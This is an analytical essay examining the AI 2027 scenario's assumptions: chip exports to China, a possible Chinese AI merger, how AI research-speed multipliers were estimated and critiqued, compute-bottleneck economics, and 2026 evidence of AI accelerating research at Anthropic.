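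Much of the debate is about Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 but similar processing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that if the United States exported 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By the scenario's figures, those chips would double China's mid-2026 stock and supply more than half of what it needs to reach the August 2027 total. The 3 million figure is hypothetical, and permission to sell chips doesn't show how many arrived. Epoch's 10% share covers the whole period since 2022, so a surge in 2026 would be slow to show up in it.

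In the scenario, the White House tightens chip controls in August 2027, when it already regards the race as urgent. If the United States sold China large numbers of chips before then, the controls would have less effect, because DeepCent could keep using the chips it already had.

### Whether Beijing would centralise

The merger also requires China's leaders to care enough about AGI to take over their own technology industry. Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text, gave a reason to doubt that they do in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, where he described them as "blasé" about the prospect of American AI being one to two years more advanced than theirs. He argued that they would be more worried if they expected superintelligence, because their advantage in humanoid robots and drones would matter little against it.

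Klaassen and McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, say Western leaders have in recent years reframed the competition as a winner-takes-all race to build the most powerful model and get closest to AGI. If this is right, American talk of a race is poor evidence of what Beijing wants.

China's government supports AI computing on a large scale. Tao describes a government-led expansion across many regions, whereas the scenario sends 80% of new chips to one power station. In October 2026, Epoch AI listed six leading Chinese AI companies that still had their own businesses in apps, cloud services and licensing. These companies could nevertheless be cooperating privately. In the first stage of the scenario's merger, they would only exchange ideas, which outsiders might not notice.

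The case for expecting a merger holds even if China's leaders aren't yet committed to AGI. In the story, the General Secretary distrusts software companies and prefers manufacturing until mid-2026, when hawks in the party persuade him that he can't keep ignoring the race. The scenario therefore predicts indifference before that date. China's government has also long treated semiconductors as a priority, so it has experience directing large resources at a technology it considers strategic. Anthropic's claim that AI will soon be able to alter the balance of power between nations is self-interested, but Chinese officials could come to the same view, especially after seeing AI speed up American research.

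If they did, pooling would be the obvious response, as the chips are already in the country and no foreign government can block it. An eventual merger is therefore fairly likely if AI progress becomes as dramatic as it is in the scenario. A merger as early as mid-2026 is less plausible, because the most persuasive evidence comes later in the story. But OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while China's total in the scenario grows by a factor of only 2 to 2.4 a year. At those rates, each year of delay would shrink a merged Chinese project by 40–50% relative to the American leader.

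## The research-speed multiplier and how its values were estimated

Growth in compute explains little of the acceleration in AI 2027. Between February and August 2027, OpenBrain's compute grows from 7 million to 12 million H100e, while over roughly the same months its AI R&D progress multiplier rises from 3 to 25. Multipliers this large are the main reason DeepCent's lag of a few months becomes so important in the story, so it matters how they were estimated.

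### What the multiplier measures

A company with a multiplier of 10 makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with its AIs as it would in ten weeks without them. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), who estimate these values in the supplement *Takeoff Forecast*, define "without" to mean that researchers can't use any AI developed after 2024 to choose, design or carry out their experiments. The researchers can still experiment on such AIs and use them to generate training data.

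The multiplier covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. It leaves out growth in compute, and neither side of the comparison can add many chips.

In the comparison case, Kokotajlo and Lifland also give every company the same imaginary workforce, the one OpenBrain would have if its hiring had followed past trends. If they used each company's actual staff, OpenBrain could raise its multiplier by firing researchers, because its AIs would then be compared with a weaker team. They assume OpenBrain's projected compute for every company as well, so DeepCent's multiplier of 10 in August 2027 measures how good its AIs are. Its actual pace is lower because it has fewer chips.

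The multiplier measures the speed of research relative to human researchers working without AI. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4. Suppose human researchers halve this cost every year, and then AI raises the multiplier to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days until no improvements are left to find. If humans would have reached that limit in five to ten years, the AIs reach it in 18 to 37 days.

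The forecasters' original timelines model, which predicts when the superhuman coder arrives, missed this distinction. Lifland told AXRP that it treated a multiplier of 2 as doubling the rate of progress. But improvements become harder to find as research advances, so a company whose AI doubles its research speed today may make less progress per year than people made a few years earlier. The takeoff forecast avoids the mistake because it compares AIs with people who start from the same point and face the same remaining problems.

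### OpenBrain's values, month by month

AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, which is about half of the total, so AI progress as a whole speeds up by much less than the multiplier:

total speed-up = ½ × multiplier + ½ × 1

With a multiplier of 10, the formula gives 5.5, or "about 5x" in the scenario. The last column of the table shows the result for each of OpenBrain's values.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier | Speed-up of total progress |
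|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | Not specified | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 |

People still contribute to the June figure. Without the direction that OpenBrain's best researchers give the AIs, research would slow by half.

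The takeoff forecast assigns multipliers to the four milestones instead of to dates: 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence. These mostly agree with the story. Agent-3, a superhuman coder, has a multiplier of 4 in March, slightly below the forecast's 5. The August value of 25 matches the forecast's. In September, Agent-4 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 50, which is between the forecast's 25 and 250.

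### Why 100 times faster coding gives only 5 times faster research

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as an AI that a company could run on 5% of its compute in 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. In the scenario, by March 2027 OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 coders working at that speed.

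Coding is only one step in AI research. Someone also has to choose each experiment, wait while it runs and interpret the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over coding first, because there is a lot of code to learn from and a computer can check whether a program works. Judging whether an experiment was worth doing is harder. Researchers also spend much of their time coding. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* found that engineering tasks such as coding and debugging take longer than forming hypotheses and planning.

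A superhuman coder would make the coding itself about 100 times faster, on Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess. That alone wouldn't speed up research five times. If coding took half the time in each round of research, for example, doing it instantly would only double the pace. Their estimate of 5 depends on the coders also helping the company to get more out of its chips:

| Effect of cheap, fast coding | Factor |
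|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Identical AIs sharing the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest factor comes from moving chips to whichever project matters most at the time. Suppose a company gives its most important team 20% of its chips. If it gave that team all of them, the team would have five times as much compute but might go only 1.5 times faster, because most of the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. It makes more sense to let other teams use the other 80%. When code takes almost no time to write, the next experiment can start soon after the last one ends, and a team given all the chips can go about five times faster.

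The savings from smaller experiments and less waste are more straightforward. AI coders can check every experiment for bugs before it starts, monitor it while it runs and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. By contrast, people at leading companies often leave even medium-sized experiments running unmonitored overnight.

A simulation combining the five ranges gives a multiplier of 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 5, which they call "just a guess", partly because the same approach gives implausibly high results for more capable AIs. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to these forecasts, AI automates coding three to five years later than in the earlier model, largely because AI speeds up research less before that point.

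### How they got from 5 to 25

A superhuman AI researcher can also choose and interpret experiments. To estimate its multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland first added the benefits of better research taste to the factors they had used for the coder. Multiplying the factors gave 417, which they rejected as too high. They relied instead on two estimates that draw more on surveys.

One of these starts by imagining that everyone at OpenBrain works 30 times faster. The company's chips don't get any faster, so for each hour of thinking a researcher has only a thirtieth as much compute. To see how much this would hurt, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their current compute. The median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies depends more on compute. They then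 extended it from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth:

speed per hour of thinking = 0.4^(log 30 ÷ log 10)

They give the result as 22%, and 30 times 22% is about 7. The formula actually gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8, but this is a small error compared with the uncertainty in the 40%. Three adjustments follow:

- There are 30 times as many AI researchers as there were people. They can't run 30 times as many experiments, but they can plan each one better and do more of the work that needs few chips, so progress goes 3 times faster.
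- Every AI is as good as the best human researcher, which adds a factor of 2.5.
- The AIs are nearly all copies of each other and share the same weaknesses, which cuts progress by about half.

Multiplying 7 by these factors gives 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the factor of 2.5 from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. They had expected about 4, but the median answer was 6.25. Since a real company already has some excellent researchers, they assumed that raising everyone to the top would bring half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

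The other estimate uses interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, conducted by a team that included Tom Davidson, who researches how fast AI might improve. According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the team asked what would happen if 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times faster than a person, replaced each employee. The interviewees expected limited compute for experiments to hold back progress, but thought that so much thinking could get considerably more out of each experiment. The paper reports that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, with a high degree of uncertainty.

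Kokotajlo and Lifland took 5 as the typical answer. They doubled it, because the question was about total progress and AI speeds up only the half that comes from algorithms. They also multiplied by the factor of 2.5, because the interviewees were imagining copies of all employees, not just the best. The result was 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

The two estimates are close, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates include the same 2.5 from eight people. The step-by-step estimate also depends heavily on the 40%. If they had changed only that number, the estimate would have been about 50 with the median answer of 60%, or about 10 with the lowest answer of 20%.

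The interviews also give a reason to doubt the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5. When the interviewees separately estimated the effects of better planning, fewer bugs and so on, their estimates multiplied to a typical speed-up of 14, almost three times their direct answer of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland also built their estimate for the coder from separate effects. If it is too high by the same proportion, the coder's multiplier is only about 2.

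### How they reached 250 and 2,000

Researchers cannot report how a superintelligent colleague performs, so the higher values are extrapolated from differences between people. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superintelligent AI researcher as twice as far above the company's best human researcher in research ability as that researcher is above the median. These distances are ratios, so if the best researcher is three times as good as the median, the AI is nine times as good as the best.

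In the survey of eight, choosing experiments well accounted for a 3.25-fold difference in progress between a company of median researchers and a company of the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this figure instead of 6.25 because, by this stage, AIs already do all the engineering. Two such steps multiply progress by 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

AI 2027's Takeoff Forecast estimates that artificial superintelligence is about one and a quarter jumps of the same size further on. Superintelligence has to outdo the whole field instead of one company's staff, and be superhuman at every other cognitive task, though the forecast expects much of the skill at AI research to carry over. One and a quarter jumps would multiply the speed of progress by almost 18. The forecast reduces this to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, which raises the research-speed multiplier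 from 250 to 2,000.

All of this assumes that AI can keep improving at choosing experiments well beyond the level of the best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it could eventually become at least 1,000 times better at this. They point out that the best researchers are much better than the good ones, and that the differences don't seem to shrink near the top. If human ability were close to a natural limit, they would expect the best people to be bunched together just below it. That is a fair reason to expect some room for improvement, but it gives little basis for estimating how much. They call their own reasoning on this point highly speculative.

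The race with China depends less on the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 than on the lower ones. China steals Agent-2 when OpenBrain's multiplier is about 3, and the committee votes on Agent-4 when it is 50 or somewhat more. The higher values apply only after that vote and affect how quickly OpenBrain could extend its lead in the last months of 2027. The forecasters think the story would be much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000.

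### How many research-years separate the milestones

To turn multipliers into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland also needed to know how much research lies between one milestone and the next. They measure it in research-years, the years OpenBrain's human researchers would need if they could study and improve the earlier AI but not use it to help with the research. This assumes the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same.

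For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, they considered four possibilities:

- The first superhuman coder already has the other skills, or very nearly (15%). No further research is needed.
- It needs new training exercises that take no more compute than the coder did (25%). People would need about 2 years.
- It needs new exercises that take much more compute, so researchers must first make training more efficient (30%). This would take about 5 years.
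- It needs a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from far less data (30%). This would also take about 5 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise this as a 15% chance of zero years and otherwise a median of 4 years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. The estimate for a scientific advance draws on game-playing AIs. They count about a decade from AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, to EfficientZero, which can learn a game from very little experience. The gap was actually about six years, from 2015 to 2021, but that still fits their guess that such obstacles take years, not decades, to overcome.

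The next step uses a simple model of diminishing returns. Each time the total amount of research doubles, AI ability rises by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that OpenBrain needs 10 research-years in total to produce an AI as good as its median researcher, and another 5 to match its best. The total therefore grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15. By definition, the superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far again, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice more:

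15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 ≈ 19 research-years

The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If the step from median to best takes 10 research-years instead of 5, the total doubles from 10 research-years to 20, and the two further doublings required take another 60. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the step could take anywhere from 1 to 25 research-years, so their 80% interval for reaching the superintelligent AI researcher runs from 2.3 research-years to 380.

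The same model gives a median of 95 research-years for the final step to superintelligence, with an interval from 2.4 to a million. The forecasters suspect the upper end is too high, but they can imagine progress slowing dramatically at this stage if nobody adds more training compute.

Lifland told AXRP that the research-years were rougher estimates than the multipliers, and that the method's main weakness was the difficulty of knowing how to ask anyone about the research-years. Researchers can say from experience how losing most of their chips would affect their work, but nobody has comparable experience of trying to improve a superhuman coder without using it.

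### Turning research-years into months

The simplest calculation divides the research-years by the multiplier. At a constant 5, four research-years take 0.8 of a year, or almost ten months. But the AIs improve along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation therefore raises the multiplier exponentially from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. If it rises with the share of the work already done, the calendar time is:

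time = (research-years ÷ *a*) × (1 − *a*/*b*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*)

where *a* is the multiplier at the start and *b* the multiplier at the end. For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, *a* is 5, *b* is 25, and the four research-years take 0.4 of a year, just under five months. The first of them takes two months and the last only about 18 days.

Starting from March 2027, this calculation gives a multiplier of 10 after three months and 25 after just under five. In the story, OpenBrain reaches 10 in June and 25 in August. The published median for this step is slightly shorter, at 0.3 years, because it includes the 15% chance that the step takes no time.

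| Step | Research-years, median (80% interval) | Multiplier | Calendar years, median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 (0.04 to about 6) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 (0.01 to over 100) |

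The "about 6" in the table comes from applying the formula to 380 research-years. The supplement prints 56, probably a misprint for 5.6, since its summary puts the end of the same interval in 2034.

The second step needs almost five times as many research-years as the first, and the third needs five times as many as the second. The later steps still take no longer in calendar time, because the multiplier grows faster than the amount of work. Three steps of median length add up to about nine months, which would bring superintelligence in December 2027, as in the scenario. The simulation's median for the whole sequence is later, in April 2028, because any step could exceed its median length by far more than it could fall short of it, so delays tend to outweigh time saved when the steps are added together. The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

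Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected slower progress. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years for the step from coder to researcher. Three estimated the step to the superintelligent AI researcher and expected it to take a full year, even though they thought it needed only 11.5 research-years instead of 19. These figures imply an average speed-up of around 12, compared with more than 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how much AI speeds up research, and less about how much research is needed.

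Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation varies the research-years but uses fixed multipliers, so even its very wide intervals leave out this kind of disagreement. Their step-by-step estimate of the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier had a 90% interval of 8 to 139. If the multiplier started at 8 and grew tenfold, 19 research-years would take eleven months instead of the simulation's under four. If it started at 139, with the same tenfold growth, they would take less than three weeks.

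## Whether AI would speed up AI research this much

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers assume that a company can make up for scarce chips with more and better thinking. By early 2025 Epoch AI had argued that AI research would soon run short of compute, using economists' standard formula for how far one input can replace another.

### How far thinking can replace compute

The formula is called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Applied to AI research, it gives the pace of progress *Y* from the amount of compute *K* and the amount of thinking *L*, all set to 1 at the start:

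*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well thinking and chips can replace each other. If ρ is zero or higher, more thinking can always speed up research. If ρ is negative, the company's research can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting pace without more chips, however many AIs it runs.

Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used American manufacturing as an example. Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for that sector corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. The ceiling would then be about 6, so OpenBrain could never reach its August 2027 multiplier of 25. Reaching 25 would require a ρ above about −0.22, and reaching 2,000 would require one above −0.09. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Davidson sets out the argument for such a ceiling and then disputes it, reports that estimates from across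 the economy imply ceilings of 2 to 100.

Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varies by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply the thinking in a research company by thousands. They measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Most also cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms adapt how they work to the inputs they have, and estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast AIs could reorganise a company's research in days or weeks.

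Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, and that better algorithms let them run more experiments with the same compute. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a given model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't provide more of those. Davidson replies that such experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence that the scarcity of large experiments doesn't limit progress very tightly, although the companies were also hiring quickly, which could have hidden some of its effect.

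The ceiling also depends on where the calculation starts. If a company had today's chips but only one researcher, the formula would limit it to six times that researcher's pace, but hiring a thousand colleagues would surely achieve more. The formula gives thinking and compute a weight of one half each, on the assumption that they matter equally today, which nobody has shown.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The exact value matters quite early in AI 2027, although Davidson says it matters little in the early stages. With 625 times as much thinking, research goes 25 times faster if ρ is 0, but only about 9 times faster if ρ is −0.2. At −0.2, a multiplier of 25 would require three million times as much thinking. Davidson's reasons for expecting a high ceiling also overlap with AI 2027's. He cites the same survey of eight researchers and refers readers to Kokotajlo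 and Lifland's takeoff forecast, so his view is not independent support for their multipliers.

He gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as better algorithms improving AI as much in under a year as 100,000 times more training compute would, without any new chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during this period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that suggests each can easily replace the other. The paper's measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 when ρ is positive and below 1 when ρ is negative. The estimate was 2.58, which implies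 no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, and the estimate fell to about zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing unless the company can also run more of these experiments. They don't claim to know which version is right. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Because that assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with nine times as much compute going to experiments as to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote that paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

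The AI Futures Project accepts that compute limits what coders can do. Lifland told AXRP that in the project's newer model, unlimited coding labour speeds up research by about 15 times at most. But in the same model, an AI with five times better research taste gets five times as much out of each experiment, which is as good as having five times as many chips. If this is right, OpenBrain could reach June 2027's research multiplier of 10 mostly through coding, but August's multiplier of 25 requires AIs that are very good at choosing experiments. In the scenario, they acquire this skill at about that time.

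Training data could also run short. Past progress relied on rapidly growing amounts of it, and that growth can't continue indefinitely. Forethought replies that better software already means getting the same ability from less data as well as less compute. Lifland still lengthens his forecasts slightly to allow for a data shortage. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a different limit, the research tasks that only people can do. Making AI cheaper to run gives a company more labour for the tasks AI can already handle, but the tasks that need people then slow the research. In this model, whether an intelligence explosion happens depends partly on how quickly more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that need people. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute over ρ.

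### Errors in the published speed-ups

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It examines the roughly 300 lines of code used to predict when the superhuman coder will arrive. Those predictions depend on how much AI speeds up research before then. The higher multipliers for research speed come from the separate takeoff forecast.

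A general complaint of titotal's was that the model had very little empirical support. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they would have liked more, but that nobody could yet test every part of a model that included all the important factors. They paid titotal $500 for pointing out several mistakes. In the discussion that followed, Lifland admitted that he had probably fitted some parameters to his existing beliefs without meaning to, and agreed that the many free parameters were a reason to distrust the forecasts.

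Their answer on speed-ups was weaker. They said they hadn't looked closely at that part of the critique, that it mostly addressed an older version of the model, and that the effect of AI on research seemed intuitively reasonable.

Six months later, while building the AI Futures Model of December 2025, they found that the effect had been too large. The old code had a bug in how it estimated the speed-up from AIs between today's level and the superhuman coder. Fixing it accounted for about half of the reduction in these speed-ups, and a change in assumptions accounted for the rest. The old model was meant to give an AI halfway to the superhuman coder half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If AI started with no effect and the superhuman coder had a multiplier of 5, the halfway AI would have a multiplier of about 2.2. The new model gives the halfway AI a smaller speed-up and puts more of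 the gain later, as AI approaches the superhuman coder.

These corrections, together with diminishing returns that the old model left out, delay the superhuman coder by about two years in the new model's central case, out of a total delay of five. Lifland told AXRP that another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out problems to him before titotal did. He still rejects titotal's view that this kind of modelling has little value.

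### Whether the acceleration would last

AI research can keep accelerating only if the AIs improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. In Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the outcome depends on the initial speed-up, the returns to further research, how much is lost when more researchers work in parallel, and how far software is from its limits.

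The AI Futures Model expresses the race between better AI and harder problems with two numbers. To make software ten times more efficient, a company has to multiply all the research it has ever done by 10^β. The better AI that results has better research taste, which multiplies the company's research effort by 10^*M*. Therefore:

time for the next tenfold improvement = time for the last one × 10^(β − *M*)

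If *M* is larger than β, each improvement arrives sooner than the one before. If β is larger, progress slows down unless something else improves, such as the supply of chips.

In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long if only research taste improved. If the first doubling takes three months, six doublings take about nine months at the old ratio and thirty at the new one. The new model predicts faster progress than this comparison suggests, because it also includes growing compute and better coding. In 38% of its simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last, and 17% of the simulations are at least as aggressive as the original forecast.

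Lifland's median estimate of the time from automated coding to superintelligence is now about two years, compared with nine months in AI 2027. Part of the difference is that the new model starts from an "automated coder", which only has to replace a company's human coders, a lower bar than AI 2027's superhuman coder.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a delay that the earlier models had left out. A company has to train a new AI with a better algorithm before it can use the improvement, and training takes time. A company with a multiplier of 50 could discover years' worth of improvements during a single training run and still be using the old AI. Including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have missed other steps. To allow for this, their colleague Brendan Halstead gives a 25% chance that the first stage of the takeoff, from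 automated coding to AI as good as top experts at almost everything, takes at least six months regardless of the forecasting model's results.

In the same update, Lifland also slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AIs improve at research taste, because preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at it, at least on tasks with answers that a tester could check. If the result also holds for choosing research directions, where it may take months to see whether a choice was right, AIs could overcome the main limit on automated coders sooner than he had expected.

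### How much AI sped up research in 2026

The highest figures come from Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, heavy users of its coding tool typically reported that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast. In an internal survey in April 2026, the average answer was 4 times as fast. These are opinions about individual work, and people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them. A study by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, found that AI made coding only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

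In August 2026 Kokotajlo weighed these sources and estimated that coding at the leading companies was about twice as fast with AI. Even if all the thinking at a company were twice as fast, not just the coding, the CES formula would give a multiplier of about 1.4, whether ρ is 0 or −0.4. That is slightly less than AI 2027's 1.5 for early 2026. According to the August update, AI as a whole was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and research speed-ups were further behind than most other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

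METR published stronger evidence on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic at the company's invitation. The team studied test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

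One estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

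METR measured total progress, of which algorithms provide half in AI 2027. Its results therefore convert to multipliers as follows:

multiplier = 2 × speed-up of total progress − 1

| | Speed-up of total progress | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, early 2026 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| AI 2027, January 2027, before Agent-2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| AI 2027, January 2027, with Agent-2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 | 2.8 |
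| METR, counting only the 80% due to AI | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| METR, lowest and highest results from different methods | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.2 to 4.8 |

The main estimate puts Anthropic ahead of the scenario, even after allowing for causes other than AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also describes the real pace as several months ahead of AI 2027. He reports that Anthropic's estimate, published six weeks earlier with Claude Opus 5.5, was a speed-up of at least 1.5. The case for a faster pace depends largely on the unreleased models. Without them, he notes, one could argue that one model was unusually good and that the underlying rate hadn't changed.

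The estimate still depends heavily on the method, and the lowest result would put Anthropic behind the scenario. Many of the tests also have clear right answers, and Lorica notes that progress on harder real-world work could be slower. METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but the data came from Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as agreeing with many of METR's conclusions but saying that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

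Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This is roughly compatible with progress that is only about twice as fast, because the CES formula predicts something similar. Twelve times as much thinking gives a multiplier of 3.5 if ρ is 0 and 2.6 if ρ is −0.4, and METR's main estimate implies 2.8. The data therefore fit both sides of the argument about compute, which disagree much more about what happens when AI multiplies the amount of thinking by hundreds or thousands.

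### Whether the speed-up is feeding itself

According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as overall progress at the company that is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She also thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

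Doubling the pace once doesn't mean that it will keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if companies stopped adding staff and compute. Each improvement in algorithms produces a better AI, which helps to find the next improvement. They estimate the strength of this loop by multiplying three quantities:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year, so a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%.
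- A 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- One extra point on the index has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

Multiplied together, these figures mean that a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then to smaller and smaller ones until the effect dies out. The acceleration would sustain itself only if each point raised productivity by at least 15%.

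Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its weakest part is the 9%, which relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They also think the figure has been rising. They published in September, before METR reported that employees' estimates of their own productivity had doubled within a few months. If that increase is real, the current figure could be well above 9%.

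A self-sustaining acceleration could also be temporary. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others, in which case the parts it improves least would eventually limit overall progress. Some improvements are also limited in size. If the code running on a company's chips is 50% efficient, for example, AI can at most double its speed. METR looked for bottlenecks and saw none that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

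## How a lag in months becomes a gap in capability

If AI speeds up research as much as AI 2027 assumes, a lag of a few months can amount to decades of research without AI. AI 2027 states how many months DeepCent trails OpenBrain and how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's research, but doesn't combine the two. Combining them gives the amount of research DeepCent would need to do to catch up, measured in research-years, or the number of years the work would take people without AI.

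| Date | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Gap in research-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | about 1.5 | 1.5 or less | 0.75 |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 | 10 | 2.7 |
| September 2027 | 2 months | 50 | about 16 | 4.7 |
| October 2027 | 2 months | 70 | 25 | 8 |
| November 2027, if the race continues | 3 months | 250 | 25 | 24 |

The scenario gives the lags, DeepCent's multiplier of 10, and OpenBrain's multipliers up to October. The multiplier of 70 appears only in the ending where OpenBrain slows down. For November, the table uses 250, Kokotajlo and Lifland's value for a superintelligent AI researcher, because OpenBrain has one by then. The other figures are calculated from these and do not appear in the scenario.

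DeepCent's multiplier of 10 in August is consistent with its two-month lag, because OpenBrain had the same multiplier in June.

### From months to research-years

To reach OpenBrain's current level, DeepCent has to repeat the research that OpenBrain did during the lag. Therefore:

gap in research-years = lag in years × leader's average multiplier during the lag

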